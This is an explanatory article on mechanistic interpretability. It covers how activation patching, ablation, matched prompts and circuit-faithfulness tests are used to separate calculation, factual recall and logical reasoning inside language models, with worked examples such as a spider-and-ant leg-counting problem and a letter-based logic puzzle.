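# Separating Calculation, Recall and Logic in Interpretability Studies of Language Models

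## What a controlled comparison inside a language model is

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its outputs. For language models, much of the evidence comes from controlled comparisons. A researcher runs a model on two prompts that differ in one chosen respect, compares the internal activity, and then intervenes on parts of the model to see which ones affect the answer. If the prompts differ only in whether they require arithmetic, the parts that respond to the difference may be the ones that do arithmetic. However, ordinary reasoning problems usually require several kinds of processing at once.

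The question "There are three spiders and two ants. How many legs in total?" gives the number of each animal but not how many legs each one has. To reach 36, a model has to supply 8 legs for a spider and 6 for an ant, choose the right operations (multiply the number of each animal by the number of legs it has, then add), and calculate 3×8 + 2×6.

A problem requires *numerical computation* when the model must apply an operation to numbers to get the answer, as in "How much is 24 plus 12?" It requires *knowledge retrieval* when the answer depends on a fact that isn't in the prompt, so the model can only have it from training. Such facts are stored in the model's weights and are called parametric knowledge. A problem requires *logical reasoning* when the model must work out how the stated pieces of information relate to each other, that is, what follows from them or which operation they call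 for. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of how models solve small logic puzzles, includes a nearly pure example of logical reasoning. The rules are that A or B implies C, and that D implies E. The facts are that A is true, B is false and D is true. The question is whether C is true. Answering it requires no arithmetic or knowledge of the world, yet the three models in the study, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, solved only 70% to 86% of such problems.

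The spider question is a mixed task, meaning one that needs two or three of these abilities. Its reasoning part is the choice of operations. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls this abstract formulation, which means picking out the relevant quantities and turning the text into an expression such as 36 + 47. The paper calls getting from that expression to 83 arithmetic computation. Calling the choice of operations "logical" reasoning stretches the word a little, since nobody derives a multiplication from premises the way one derives C from A. These definitions describe what a task requires, and whether a model contains three separate mechanisms to match is an empirical question.

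### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. The vector starts as a representation of the token alone, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. In Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), the stream has 4,096 numbers at each position, and 32 layers add to it.

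A layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads take information from the vector at one token and add it to the vector at a later one. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes one common reading, in which an MLP resembles a memory. Each of its neurons responds to a pattern in the incoming vector and adds a stored vector in proportion to the match. In the spider question, an MLP at the word "spiders" might add something that encodes eight legs, and an attention head might carry it to the end of the prompt. But MLPs also turn up in studies of arithmetic, so we can't tell which ability a component serves from its type alone.

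The model generates its answer one token at a time. It multiplies the final vector at the last position of the prompt by a matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. Another function then turns the scores into probabilities. Attention at each position draws only on that position and earlier ones, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt, and many experiments focus on it. Because the final vector is a sum, the contributions of heads and MLP layers to each score also add up, apart from a rescaling step.

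### Activation patching

A component may be active while the model does a sum without the answer depending on it. Activation patching tests for dependence by copying an internal activation from one run into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt, here the spider question with the answer 36, and the researcher saves its activations.
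2. In the changed run, the model processes a counterfactual version. "There are three spiders and four ants" will do, with the answer 48.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the changed prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one component with the saved one from the clean run. Everything after that point in the model then recomputes.

If the output moves back towards 36, the component carries information that differs between the prompts and affects the answer. The researcher repeats the third run for every head, or for every MLP layer at every position, to map how much each one changes the output. The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

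The usual measure starts from the difference between two scores, the logit for 36 minus the logit for 48. With invented numbers:

| Run | Score for 36 | Score for 48 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Changed | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Patched | 12 | 11 | 1 |

The patching effect is the share of the gap that the patch restores:

effect = (patched − changed) / (clean − changed)

Here that gives (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5, so the component restores half of the difference. Cheng and colleagues average this same ratio over many pairs of prompts. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 means full recovery, but *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out that scores can fall outside this range. A patch that pushes the output further towards 48 scores below 0, and one that overshoots the clean run scores above 1.

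Probabilities are easier to read than logits, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) argue in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that logits are closer to how the model works, because components add to them directly. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Subtracting one answer's logit from the other's also removes anything that raises both equally, such as the effect of a component that favours numbers in general.

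The measure can give a positive score to a patch that only damages the model. Suppose a patch makes the scores for 36 and 48 both drop to 7. The difference is now 0, and the formula returns (0 + 2)/6, or about 0.33. The patch has not restored the right answer, and the result is positive only because the wrong answer's score fell further than the right one's. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two scores separately for this reason. Effects from different papers also may not be comparable. For instance, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, average the relative changes in the probabilities of the two answers, which gives numbers on another scale.

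Patching is based on causal mediation analysis, which *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied to language models. In the paper's example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their health. The drug has a direct effect on their health and an indirect effect through the aspirin, the mediator. In a language model, the prompt corresponds to the drug and a head or neuron to the aspirin. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) defines the indirect effect more generally as the difference in output when the input stays fixed and the mediator changes from its natural value to some other value. In the patching formula, the numerator is an indirect effect and the denominator is the total effect of changing the prompt. Unlike doctors, who can't observe the same patient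 both with and without a drug, researchers can run the same prompt with and without the intervention. The shares for different components need not add up to 1, because the clean activation of a late component already reflects the clean activations of the earlier ones that fed it, so the same information can count several times.

### Ablation, necessity and sufficiency

Ablation is a less specific intervention, in which the researcher switches a component off by replacing its activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset, then checks which tasks the model does worse on. Heimersheim and Nanda find the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Their larger objection is that ablation doesn't distinguish between the kinds of information a component might handle. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in", its activations encode that the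 text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a location. Ablating a component hurts the answer if the component matters to any of these. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and holds the rest constant. By the same argument, if removing a head makes the model fail the spider question, the head might take part in the arithmetic, or it might do something that every English question needs.

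Patching can run in either direction. Copying clean activations into the changed run tests whether a component is *sufficient* to restore the answer, while copying changed activations into the clean run tests whether it is *necessary* to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other, and a mixed task shows why. Suppose that in an idealised model, component A carries the 8, component B carries the 6, and component C works out the total. The changed prompt swaps both animals to give "three birds and two dogs", with 3×2 + 2×4 = 14 legs.

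Restoring A alone gives 3×8 + 2×4 = 32, and restoring B alone gives 3×2 + 2×6 = 18. Of the three, only C brings back 36 when restored alone. A researcher who tested only for sufficiency, and counted only full recovery, would find C, which computes, and miss A and B, which recall. Testing for necessity identifies all three, because breaking any one of them in the clean run changes the answer from 36.

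Redundancy causes the opposite error. If either of two components can do the job, breaking one leaves the answer intact and makes that component look unnecessary. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads" in real models that contribute little until another head is broken, then take over part of its work. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so breaking the original head revealed that it mattered but greatly understated how much.

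A careful study therefore tests both ways. For its logic puzzles, *A Implies B* changes which variable the question asks about, copies activations from the changed prompt into the normal run, and notes which attention heads shift the answer. Those heads form the proposed circuit, the small set of components that together carry out the task. The sufficiency test then replaces everything outside the circuit and checks that the answer holds. Even when the circuit passes, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an ablation supports only a claim about its effect on the tested prompts. It doesn't establish that the circuit is the only part of the model that could produce the behaviour.

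### Single and double dissociations

Suppose that ablating a set of heads cuts a model's accuracy on sums from 90% to 50% and barely changes its accuracy on factual questions. This result, called a single dissociation, does not show that these are "arithmetic heads", because sums may be easier to disrupt than factual recall. If any damage of that size lowers accuracy on sums before accuracy on facts, the same pattern will appear in a model that has no arithmetic heads.

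Neuropsychologists faced this problem with brain-injured patients and dealt with it by also looking for the reverse pattern. Suppose that ablating a second set of heads makes the model fail the factual questions but not the sums. Fragility can't explain both results, because sums would have to be both more and less fragile than factual questions. This pattern, called a double dissociation, is therefore stronger evidence than either result alone, but it doesn't prove that the two abilities are separate. The tasks may also differ in other ways. For example, the sums have answers in digits and the factual questions have answers in words, so either set of heads might be handling the form of the answer.

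### Three kinds of control

A control is a comparison that rules out another explanation of an effect. These studies use matched prompts, comparison tasks and random interventions of equal size, and each addresses a different one.

Matched prompts are alike except for one deliberate change, so comparing them cancels out what they share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching activations between them finds components that respond to the person, but not those that only indicate that the answer should be a country. Cheng and colleagues build some pairs of word problems with the same numbers but different operations, such as 5 + 3 and 5 − 3, and others with the same operation but different numbers.

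The prompts in a comparison can be matched closely. Stolfo and colleagues first gave the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J pairs of arithmetic questions with different operands, and found large effects in MLP layers around layer 20 at the last position. Those layers might have been carrying either the operands or the result, so they then used pairs with different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The effect of those MLP layers dropped sharply, which ties them to the result, while the pattern for attention hardly changed.

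Some researchers have added random noise to the key words instead of using a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effects in the MLP layers had a clear peak, two to five times as high as with matched prompts. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces, and they recommend matched prompts. Matched prompts can also mislead, because changing one word may change how much the model needs each of several abilities.

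Comparison tasks test whether the component also serves tasks that lack the ability under study, which no matched pair can show. Stolfo and colleagues added a task in which the model only has to repeat a number from the prompt, and another with factual questions. Repeating a number gives a numerical answer, as arithmetic does, but needs no calculation. A layer with equally large effects on repetition and arithmetic would be a layer for handling numbers. The researchers report that the comparison supports a pattern specific to arithmetic.

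The simplest of these controls is a random intervention of equal size. The researcher ablates the same number of randomly chosen heads, or adds a random vector of the same length as the one under test. Without a chance baseline, a good score can mislead. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which automatic explanations of a model's features scored well even on random structure. They trace the risk to studies that don't define precisely the quantity to be measured, where even a well-designed metric may validate something hardly different from a random baseline. Zhang and Nanda use a related control that takes less computation, counting a head as detected only if its effect lies two standard deviations from the average over all heads. For the fragile sums above, a random baseline would remove much of the doubt. If ablating the same number of random heads leaves accuracy near 90%, then the fall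 to 50% is due to the choice of heads rather than to damage in general.

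## Why changing one part of a reasoning problem changes several abilities

Two prompts that differ by one word can differ in most of the steps that lead to the answer. In the spider question, the products depend on the leg counts and the sum depends on the products, so a change to an early step affects the later ones.

Suppose a researcher wants to find where a model recalls leg counts, and replaces "spiders" with "beetles" in a problem that asks how many legs three spiders and two ants have in total. Beetles have six legs, so the model now has to recall a 6 instead of an 8. But the first product also drops from 24 to 18 and the total from 36 to 30, so components that do arithmetic will respond too. The reasoning may also change, because ants have six legs as well. The model could count five insects and multiply once, which doesn't work for spiders and ants.

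| Change to the question | Leg counts to recall | Animals stated | First product | Last step | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 and 6 | 3 and 2 | 24 | 24 + 12 | 36 |
| "Beetles" for "spiders" | 6 and 6 | 3 and 2 | 18 | 18 + 12 | 30 |
| "How many more legs do the spiders have than the ants?" | 8 and 6 | 3 and 2 | 24 | 24 − 12 | 12 |
| "Four beetles" for "three spiders" | 6 and 6 | 4 and 2 | 24 | 24 + 12 | 36 |

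Changing the question to how many more legs the spiders have leaves the facts and both products the same. The researcher meant to change only the choice of operation, which is part of logical reasoning, but the calculation and the answer also change. A different operation gives the same answer only for unusual numbers, as with 2 + 2 and 2 × 2.

The "four beetles" prompt changes the recalled fact and the count but keeps the product and the answer. If a researcher copies the recalled 8 from the original run into this one, an idealised model calculates 4×8 + 12 = 44. Copying the 3 gives 3×6 + 12 = 30. Copying the first product changes nothing, because it is 24 in both runs. Researchers can therefore use this pair to find components that carry the inputs, but not those that carry the product or the total, which is why Stolfo and colleagues used pairs with equal results in their arithmetic experiment.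 Because both prompts have the same answer, the usual patching effect is undefined, and the researcher has to use another measure, such as how far the score for 36 falls.

### Why subtraction fails

Researchers could compare a task that requires an ability with one that doesn't, and attribute the difference to that ability. This works only if each ability contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others.

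Suppose a model recalls the right leg counts with probability 0.9, calculates correctly with probability 0.5 and chooses the right operations with probability 0.9. If it needs all three and they succeed independently, its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405. To measure what knowledge contributes, a researcher adds the leg counts to the prompt, which raises the first probability to 1. The researcher then repeats the comparison with a calculator that makes the arithmetic perfect.

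| | Arithmetic at 0.5 | Arithmetic perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Model recalls the facts | 0.405 | 0.81 |
| Prompt supplies the facts | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Gain from supplying them | 0.045 | 0.09 |

The gain from supplying the facts doubles when the arithmetic is perfect, although the model recalls leg counts equally well in both columns. A correct fact helps only if the calculation also succeeds, and perfect arithmetic makes that twice as likely. Supplying the facts multiplies accuracy by 1.11 in both columns, so a ratio is a better measure than a difference in this example, but only because recall and calculation are independent and their probabilities multiply. If a model has memorised 36 as the answer to this question, it can answer without the leg counts, and neither a difference nor a ratio measures how well it recalls facts about spiders.

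The same thing can happen inside the model. Patching the recalled number of legs per spider from 8 to 6 changes the total by 6 when there are three spiders and by 20 when there are ten. The patch's effect can therefore depend on the number of spiders, which has nothing to do with knowledge.

Brain-imaging researchers met this problem earlier with a method called cognitive subtraction. They scanned people during two tasks, chosen so that the second added a single mental operation to the first, and subtracted the first pattern of brain activity from the second. *The Trouble with Cognitive Subtraction* (Friston, Price and colleagues, 1996) criticised the method for assuming pure insertion, the idea that a new operation can enter a task without changing how the brain carries out the rest. The paper favoured factorial designs, which vary two operations independently, so that researchers can measure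 an interaction rather than assume there isn't one. The table above shows a small factorial design, and its interaction is the 0.045 difference between the two gains.

Putting the leg counts in the prompt probably violates pure insertion too. The model no longer has to recall that spiders have 8 legs, but it now has to find the 8 in the text and connect it to the spiders, which the original question didn't require.

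### Difficulty

A change can also make a problem harder without changing which abilities it needs. Changing "three spiders" to "seventeen spiders" replaces 3×8 with 17×8, which is harder to calculate. Changing the operation has a similar effect. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, tested four models on adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits. Llama-3.1 8B got 96% of the additions right and 88% of the subtractions, and Gemma-2 2B got 65% and 43%. A component that responds to "how many more" but not to "in total" might therefore be tracking the model's confidence in its answer rather than the operation.

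In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried to hold difficulty constant while changing what a model could have memorised. They altered a rule that each of 11 tasks usually assumes, which changes the right answers but not the general procedure. For instance, models had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, write programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and draw logical conclusions from premises that contradict common sense. GPT-4 and three other models of the time beat chance on most of the altered tasks, but did consistently worse than on the usual ones. The researchers concluded that the models rely at least partly on procedures that only work under the familiar rules. They note that this follows only if the two versions are about equally hard.

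"Reasoning or Reciting?" tests addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, chosen partly because they are similar in difficulty to base 10. For carrying, at least, base 9 is a close match on average: two random digits produce a carry 44% of the time, compared with 45% in base 10. Individual sums can still differ a lot. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89, with no carrying. In base 9, both columns carry and the answer is 100. Matching average difficulty across a dataset may be enough for comparing accuracies, but patching compares one prompt with another, so the prompts in each pair need to match in difficulty.

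A model might also fail because it ignored the instruction to use base 9. Wu and colleagues therefore add a comprehension check, which is an easier question that depends on the same altered rule. For base 9, they ask which number comes after 18. The answer is 20, so a model that answers 19 is still working in base 10. For the logic problems, they show the original and the rewritten premise and ask which is true. They acknowledge relying on intuition to judge that a check is simpler than the task. Patching studies could add a similar check by asking the model which operation each question calls for before comparing "in total" with "how many more".

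### Tokens, stored facts and failed items

Patching requires prompts with the same number of tokens. The natural way to remove recall from the spider question is to add a sentence such as "A spider has eight legs", which makes the prompt longer. A researcher can add an irrelevant sentence of the same length to the other prompt, but then the prompts differ in the topic of the added sentence as well as in whether the model must recall a fact.

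The way a model tokenizes answers can also cause problems. According to Mueller and colleagues, the Llama model in their benchmark treats a numerical answer as one token, while the Qwen and Gemma models split it into digits, so 36 and 30 both begin with the token "3". If a researcher compares the spider and beetle questions in those models by the score of the answer's first token, there is no difference to restore, and calculating the patching effect means dividing by zero. Reports on GPT-2 conflict. Mueller and colleagues list it among the models with single-token answers, but Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, report that it splits most two- and three-digit numbers.

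Changing a fact can also make the prompt conflict with what the model has stored. One of the tasks in MIB states a colour and then asks for it, with four options, as in "Salmon meat is pink. What color is salmon meat?" The answer is in the text, so the task needs no recall. Llama-3.1 8B got 92% of the 50 test questions right. Accuracy fell to 72% when the colour was changed, as in yellow salmon, and to 70% when the noun was changed, as in a pink banana. With both changes, which gives a yellow banana, it was 96%. The simplest explanation is that Llama still retrieves the usual colour, which then competes with the stated one. The effect was smaller in Gemma-2 2B, which fell only to 92% for the changed noun, and absent in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, which stayed at 100% throughout. Adding "suppose spiders have six legs" to remove recall from a problem may therefore introduce a conflict instead. Unbelievable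 premises can distort judgements of logical validity in a similar way.

Finally, the model may get some of the problems wrong. If it barely prefers the right answer on the original prompt, the patching effect becomes unstable, because the formula divides by the gap between the two runs. With a gap of 0.2, a patch that moves the score difference by 0.4 has an effect of 2. Most researchers therefore keep only problems that the model solves. The model with arithmetic at 0.5 solves about 40% of its problems, so if its successes on the two prompts in a pair are independent, it solves both in 16% of pairs. The remaining pairs will tend to have easy arithmetic, so a study of them may underestimate how much the model relies on the components that handle harder sums.

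A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the ability being tested. In tests by Rai and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 got 85% of additions right when the prompt asked "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" but 17% when it asked "How much is 20 plus 40?" The sums are equally hard, so the gap must come from the wording or from how the model begins its reply. The researchers left Qwen2.5 out of their arithmetic experiments because it had low accuracy on plain sums such as "10 + 50 =", so those results all come from Llama.

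### How the changed prompt decides which circuit appears

Patching finds only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Replacing the names but keeping the pattern finds where the model represents the names. Making Mary the giver, so that the answer is John, finds the components that track who receives the milk and where that person's name appears in the sentence. If Alice gives the milk instead, no name appears twice, so the comparison finds components that detect the repetition. All of these components contribute to one behaviour, but a researcher who made only one of the changes would find only some of them.

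"How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching" recommends small changes to the prompt for exploring what each component does, and a wide range of changes for confirming a proposed circuit. Researchers who add noise instead of writing a second prompt still have to decide how much to change. Zhang and Nanda found that the model can still recover the right completion when the noise is slightly weaker than in the original experiments, so the noise level affects the result of the comparison.

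Mueller and colleagues go further and argue that the changed prompt largely defines the task. For example, if it replaces the repeated name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one rather than simply producing the right name. Their benchmark therefore fixes the changed prompts in advance. It uses seven kinds for arithmetic, shown here with their example, 27 + 64 = 91. The last two columns show what happens to the carries.

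| Changed prompt | New sum | Carry into the tens | Carry into the hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original) | 27 + 64 = 91 | Yes | No |
| Random numbers | 42 + 29 = 71 | Yes | No |
| New ones digit in the first number | 24 + 64 = 88 | No | No |
| New ones digit in the second number | 27 + 61 = 88 | No | No |
| New tens digit in the first number | 47 + 64 = 111 | Yes | Yes |
| New tens digit in the second number | 27 + 44 = 71 | Yes | No |
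| New carry from the ones | 21 + 60 = 81 | No | No |
| New carry from the tens | 77 + 64 = 141 | Yes | Yes |

Even in pure arithmetic, changing one digit can change more than one step. Replacing 27 with 24 in 27 + 64 is meant to change a ones digit, but it also removes the carry, so both digits of the answer change, from 91 to 88. Comparing 27 + 64 with 21 + 60 isolates the carry better, because the answers, 91 and 81, differ only in the tens digit.

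Mueller and colleagues mainly use random numbers in their experiments, which suits a general search for components that process the operands. But both prompts ask for a sum, so comparing them can't identify whatever detects that the question requires addition. In the spider question, detecting this is the logical part.

### One circuit for several mechanisms

The choice of examples matters as much as the choice of changes. Circuit-finding methods usually estimate how much each connection between components matters for each prompt, average the estimates over the dataset, and keep the top connections. The researcher then replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from the changed prompt and measures its faithfulness:

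faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

This has the same form as the patching effect, with "empty" meaning the model with every component replaced, so a score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

Rai and colleagues tested whether a high score means that the circuit is a single mechanism. They used two tasks that seem to rely on different circuits in Llama-3.1 8B, addition and entity binding, which requires the model to remember which object is in which box. A circuit found on addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, and one found on entity binding scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on addition. They then ran the same method on a dataset split evenly between the two tasks, again keeping the top 5% of connections. This circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

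The mixed circuit's connections suggest that the method mostly combined two circuits, although the scores alone make the result look like a common mechanism. About 28% of the connections also appear in both single-task circuits, 15% in the addition circuit alone, 55% in the box circuit alone and 2% in neither. A dataset of spider questions could likewise produce a circuit that has one set of connections for recall and another for calculation but still gets a high faithfulness score.

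To look for differences within a task, the researchers also wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of words involved, and tested whether a circuit found on one version worked on another. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of versions, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. Some failures were large. In one model, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list of eight scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object in the same list.

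Addition was more stable. Of its five pairs, three transferred in both directions and two in only one. In one example, a circuit from sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but the reverse did not hold. One might expect this if the longer sum needs everything the shorter one does and more.

These counts probably overstate how often a model uses separate mechanisms. A transfer counted as a failure whenever the loss exceeded the noise from resampling the test set, so some failures may be small. Keeping only the top 5% of connections also excludes any that rank just below that cutoff. In the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the two circuits still shared a median of 45% of their combined connections, compared with 54% for pairs that transferred in both directions. The experiment with mixed datasets is stronger evidence, because the researchers knew what they had mixed.

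As a remedy, Rai and colleagues group prompts by which connections matter for each one, then look for a circuit in each group. This grouping cleanly separated examples of different tasks. Within a task, it worked best for the seven pairs that failed both ways. For the other pairs, it wasn't consistently better than splitting the data at random.

### When the model writes out its reasoning

So far, the model has answered immediately. If it first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, the researcher no longer controls most of the text. Two questions of equal length can lead to reasoning of different lengths, so the token positions in one run no longer correspond to those in the other.

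Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, dealt with this by editing the text. They had three small reasoning models answer pairs of questions, such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. They then ended the reasoning and the answer with standard phrases and added padding tokens to the shorter text until the lengths matched. Padding can itself change a model's answer, so they discarded pairs in which the gap between the two answers' scores exceeded 5 after padding.

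Few of the 200 generated pairs were usable. In all three models, 103 had single-token answers. Removing responses that ran too long left 59, 67 and 22 pairs for the three models. The model with 22 pairs wrote the longest reasoning, so the length filter selected for questions that model could answer briefly.

Patching the critical token in the closing phrase of the reasoning restored up to about half of the difference between the answers. That token is the written conclusion, 5 or 6, so the result shows that the model uses this conclusion when it gives the final answer. It does not show how the model recalled the number of sides. Zhang and colleagues describe copying from the changed run into the clean one in their set-up but the reverse in their results, so it is also unclear whether the patch tests necessity or sufficiency.

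Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, avoided padding by aligning only one position. They gave 32 arithmetic word problems to the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters. The model wrote out its reasoning in the clean run and answered directly in the other. Both prompts included a worked example that led the model to write "The answer is" before its answer. They copied the output of each attention head at each word of the reasoning into the direct run, at the position just after that phrase.

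No single head had much effect, so the researchers patched the most influential heads at the same time. This moved the direct run towards the one with reasoning. In two control experiments, random activations did not reproduce the effect, and activations from the reasoning for a different problem had a weaker effect than those from the same problem.

The most important result for the confound is that activations from the wrong problem partly work. They come from a problem with different numbers and different people, so they can't contain the right answer. Dura and colleagues take this as evidence that some of what the heads carry supports reasoning in general, but it could also be something simpler, such as a readiness to produce a number. Comparing prompts with and without reasoning doesn't separate the two explanations, because the prompts also use different problems as worked examples.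 The model also gets 21 of the 32 problems right with reasoning but only 10 without, so the comparison is partly between right and wrong answers. In addition, the measurement covers only the first token of the answer. This Qwen model splits numbers into digits, as Mueller and colleagues note, so for an answer of 36 the measurement covers only the 3.

Switching off the selected heads raises similar doubts. Without one set of these heads, the model solved none of the 32 problems when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 12 when the same number of random heads were switched off. But it also solved only 3 when the prompt gave it the bare equation, down from 11, while switching off random heads made no difference there. The selected heads therefore matter for calculation even without a story to interpret. Switching off heads that the researchers had selected by their response to random activations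 was nearly as damaging, and the model then solved only 4 problems when it wrote out its reasoning. Some of the wrong answers came from confusing the worked example with the actual question or omitting the phrase "The answer is". These failures of reading and format would lower the score on almost any task.

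## The case for tasks with the other abilities removed

One response to these problems is to replace ordinary reasoning questions with a task that needs only one ability. *A Implies B* argues for doing this with logic. A very simple task, such as copying part of the prompt, reveals little about reasoning. Maths word problems are too complex, because researchers can't change one part at a time and trace the effect. The questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, also differ so much in wording and content that no single edit works for all of them. The same is true of ProofWriter, which gives facts and rules in English and asks whether a conclusion follows. The researchers therefore wrote a small logic puzzle with a fixed template, based on a kind of step that larger problems often contain.

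The puzzle uses capital letters for everything, which removes several of the difficulties with the spider question. Each letter is one token, so swapping one letter for another keeps the prompt the same length. The model has no stored belief about whether A is true, so a stated fact can't conflict with a remembered one. The puzzle has no numbers, so no change can make a sum harder. Results from letters, or from syllogisms written in symbols, may not apply to familiar content.

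### A puzzle with five variables

Every problem has two rules and three facts. One rule joins two letters with "or" or "and", and the other has the form "D implies E". The prompt begins with four or six solved examples, from which the model learns to write the shortest possible proof. If A is true, B is false and the question is about C, the proof is "A is true. A or B implies C; C True."

The researchers study only the first letter of this proof. To write "A", the model must already have found the rule about C, checked the two facts that it mentions, and settled on the one that matters. On "or" problems, a model that gets the proof wrong always gets this letter wrong. The template allows several changes, each of which affects the first letter differently:

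| Change | Rules | Facts | Question | First letter of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A or B implies C; D implies E | A true, B false, D true | C | A |
| Queried variable | Same | Same | E | D |
| Order of the rules | D implies E; A or B implies C | Same | C | A |
| Truth values | A or B implies C; D implies E | A false, B true, D true | C | B |
| Operator | A and B implies C; D implies E | A true, B false, D true | C | B |

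In the last row, a false B is enough to stop the rule from applying, so the proof starts with B and ends with C labeled "undetermined".

In the main experiment, the researchers changed the queried variable and measured how far patching each component moved the scores from A towards D, on a scale where 1 is a complete switch. In Gemma-2-9B, the MLP layers had effects below 0.1, except for the first, which earlier work describes as part of how the model represents individual tokens. A few attention heads had much larger effects.

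The researchers patched the parts of those heads separately to find out what the heads do. A head determines where to attend by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position. It then copies a value vector from the positions that match best. If patching the query has a large effect, the change in the question has redirected the head's attention. If only patching the value has a large effect, the head attends to the same positions in both prompts but copies different information from them.

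The 13 heads in the proposed circuit fall into four families. *Rule-locating heads* act at the queried letter and attend to the rule that ends in that letter. *Mover heads* carry this information to the colon after "Answer", where the model is about to write. At that colon, *fact-processing heads* attend to the relevant facts, and *decision heads* attend to the letter that the proof should start with. The table gives the share of attention that goes to the main target for one head from each family. For the last three families, this share counts only attention within the problem, not to the solved examples. The last column gives the circuit's score in the sufficiency test when that family's outputs also come from the changed prompt.

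| Family in Gemma-2-9B | Heads | Main target | Share of attention | Score without the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 4 | The letter that the relevant rule implies | Over 85% | −0.97 |
| Mover | 3 | The queried letter | About 50% | −0.40 |
| Fact-processing | 4 | The sentence with the relevant fact | About 60% | 0.17 |
| Decision | 2 | The first letter of the proof | About 80% | −1.11 |

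The score was 0.94 with all four families of heads in place and −1 with none of them. A score of 1 is the unaltered model's preference for the right letter, and −1 is an equally strong preference for the wrong one. Mistral-7B has the same four families, and its circuit scored 0.98. This is good evidence that a few heads carry the effect of the question. But the test did not hold the MLP layers fixed, so the sufficient set is those heads together with all the MLPs.

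Stolfo and colleagues found large effects in MLP layers when they studied arithmetic, but comparing the two studies gives only weak evidence that logic depends on attention and arithmetic on MLPs. The studies used different models. Also, changing the queried variable mainly changes which part of the prompt is relevant, and only attention can bring in information from another part of the prompt, so this change was likely to pick out attention heads.

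### What the question change leaves out

Changing the queried variable from C to E alters only one letter, but it doesn't isolate the logical step. It mostly tests whether the model has found the right rule, because the measurement compares the scores for A and D, which appear in different rules. A component that favoured both A and B over D would score well even if it did nothing to choose between A and B. That choice requires the model to apply "or" to a true fact and a false one.

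Swapping the truth values of A and B is a better test, because the relevant rule stays the same and the first letter changes from A to B. In Mistral-7B, patching the keys of one group of heads within the facts gave a score of about 0.34; the group includes two of the fact-processing heads. Patching the query of one decision head at the colon gave about 0.28. Patching the decision heads' keys within the facts had little effect, which fits the proposed order, in which one family of heads reads the truth values and passes the result to the next. In Gemma-2-9B, the same swap also identified a head that the first experiment had missed. This head reliably attends to the right fact for the plain rule but not for the "or" rule.

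Changing the operator comes closest to isolating logic, since it alters only how the two facts combine. The researchers tried it on Gemma-2-27B and found two heads that attend to the words "and" and "or" and strongly affect the answer. They found no comparable heads in the 9-billion-parameter model, but they tested that model only on "or" problems, and a model probably doesn't need to attend to a word that never changes.

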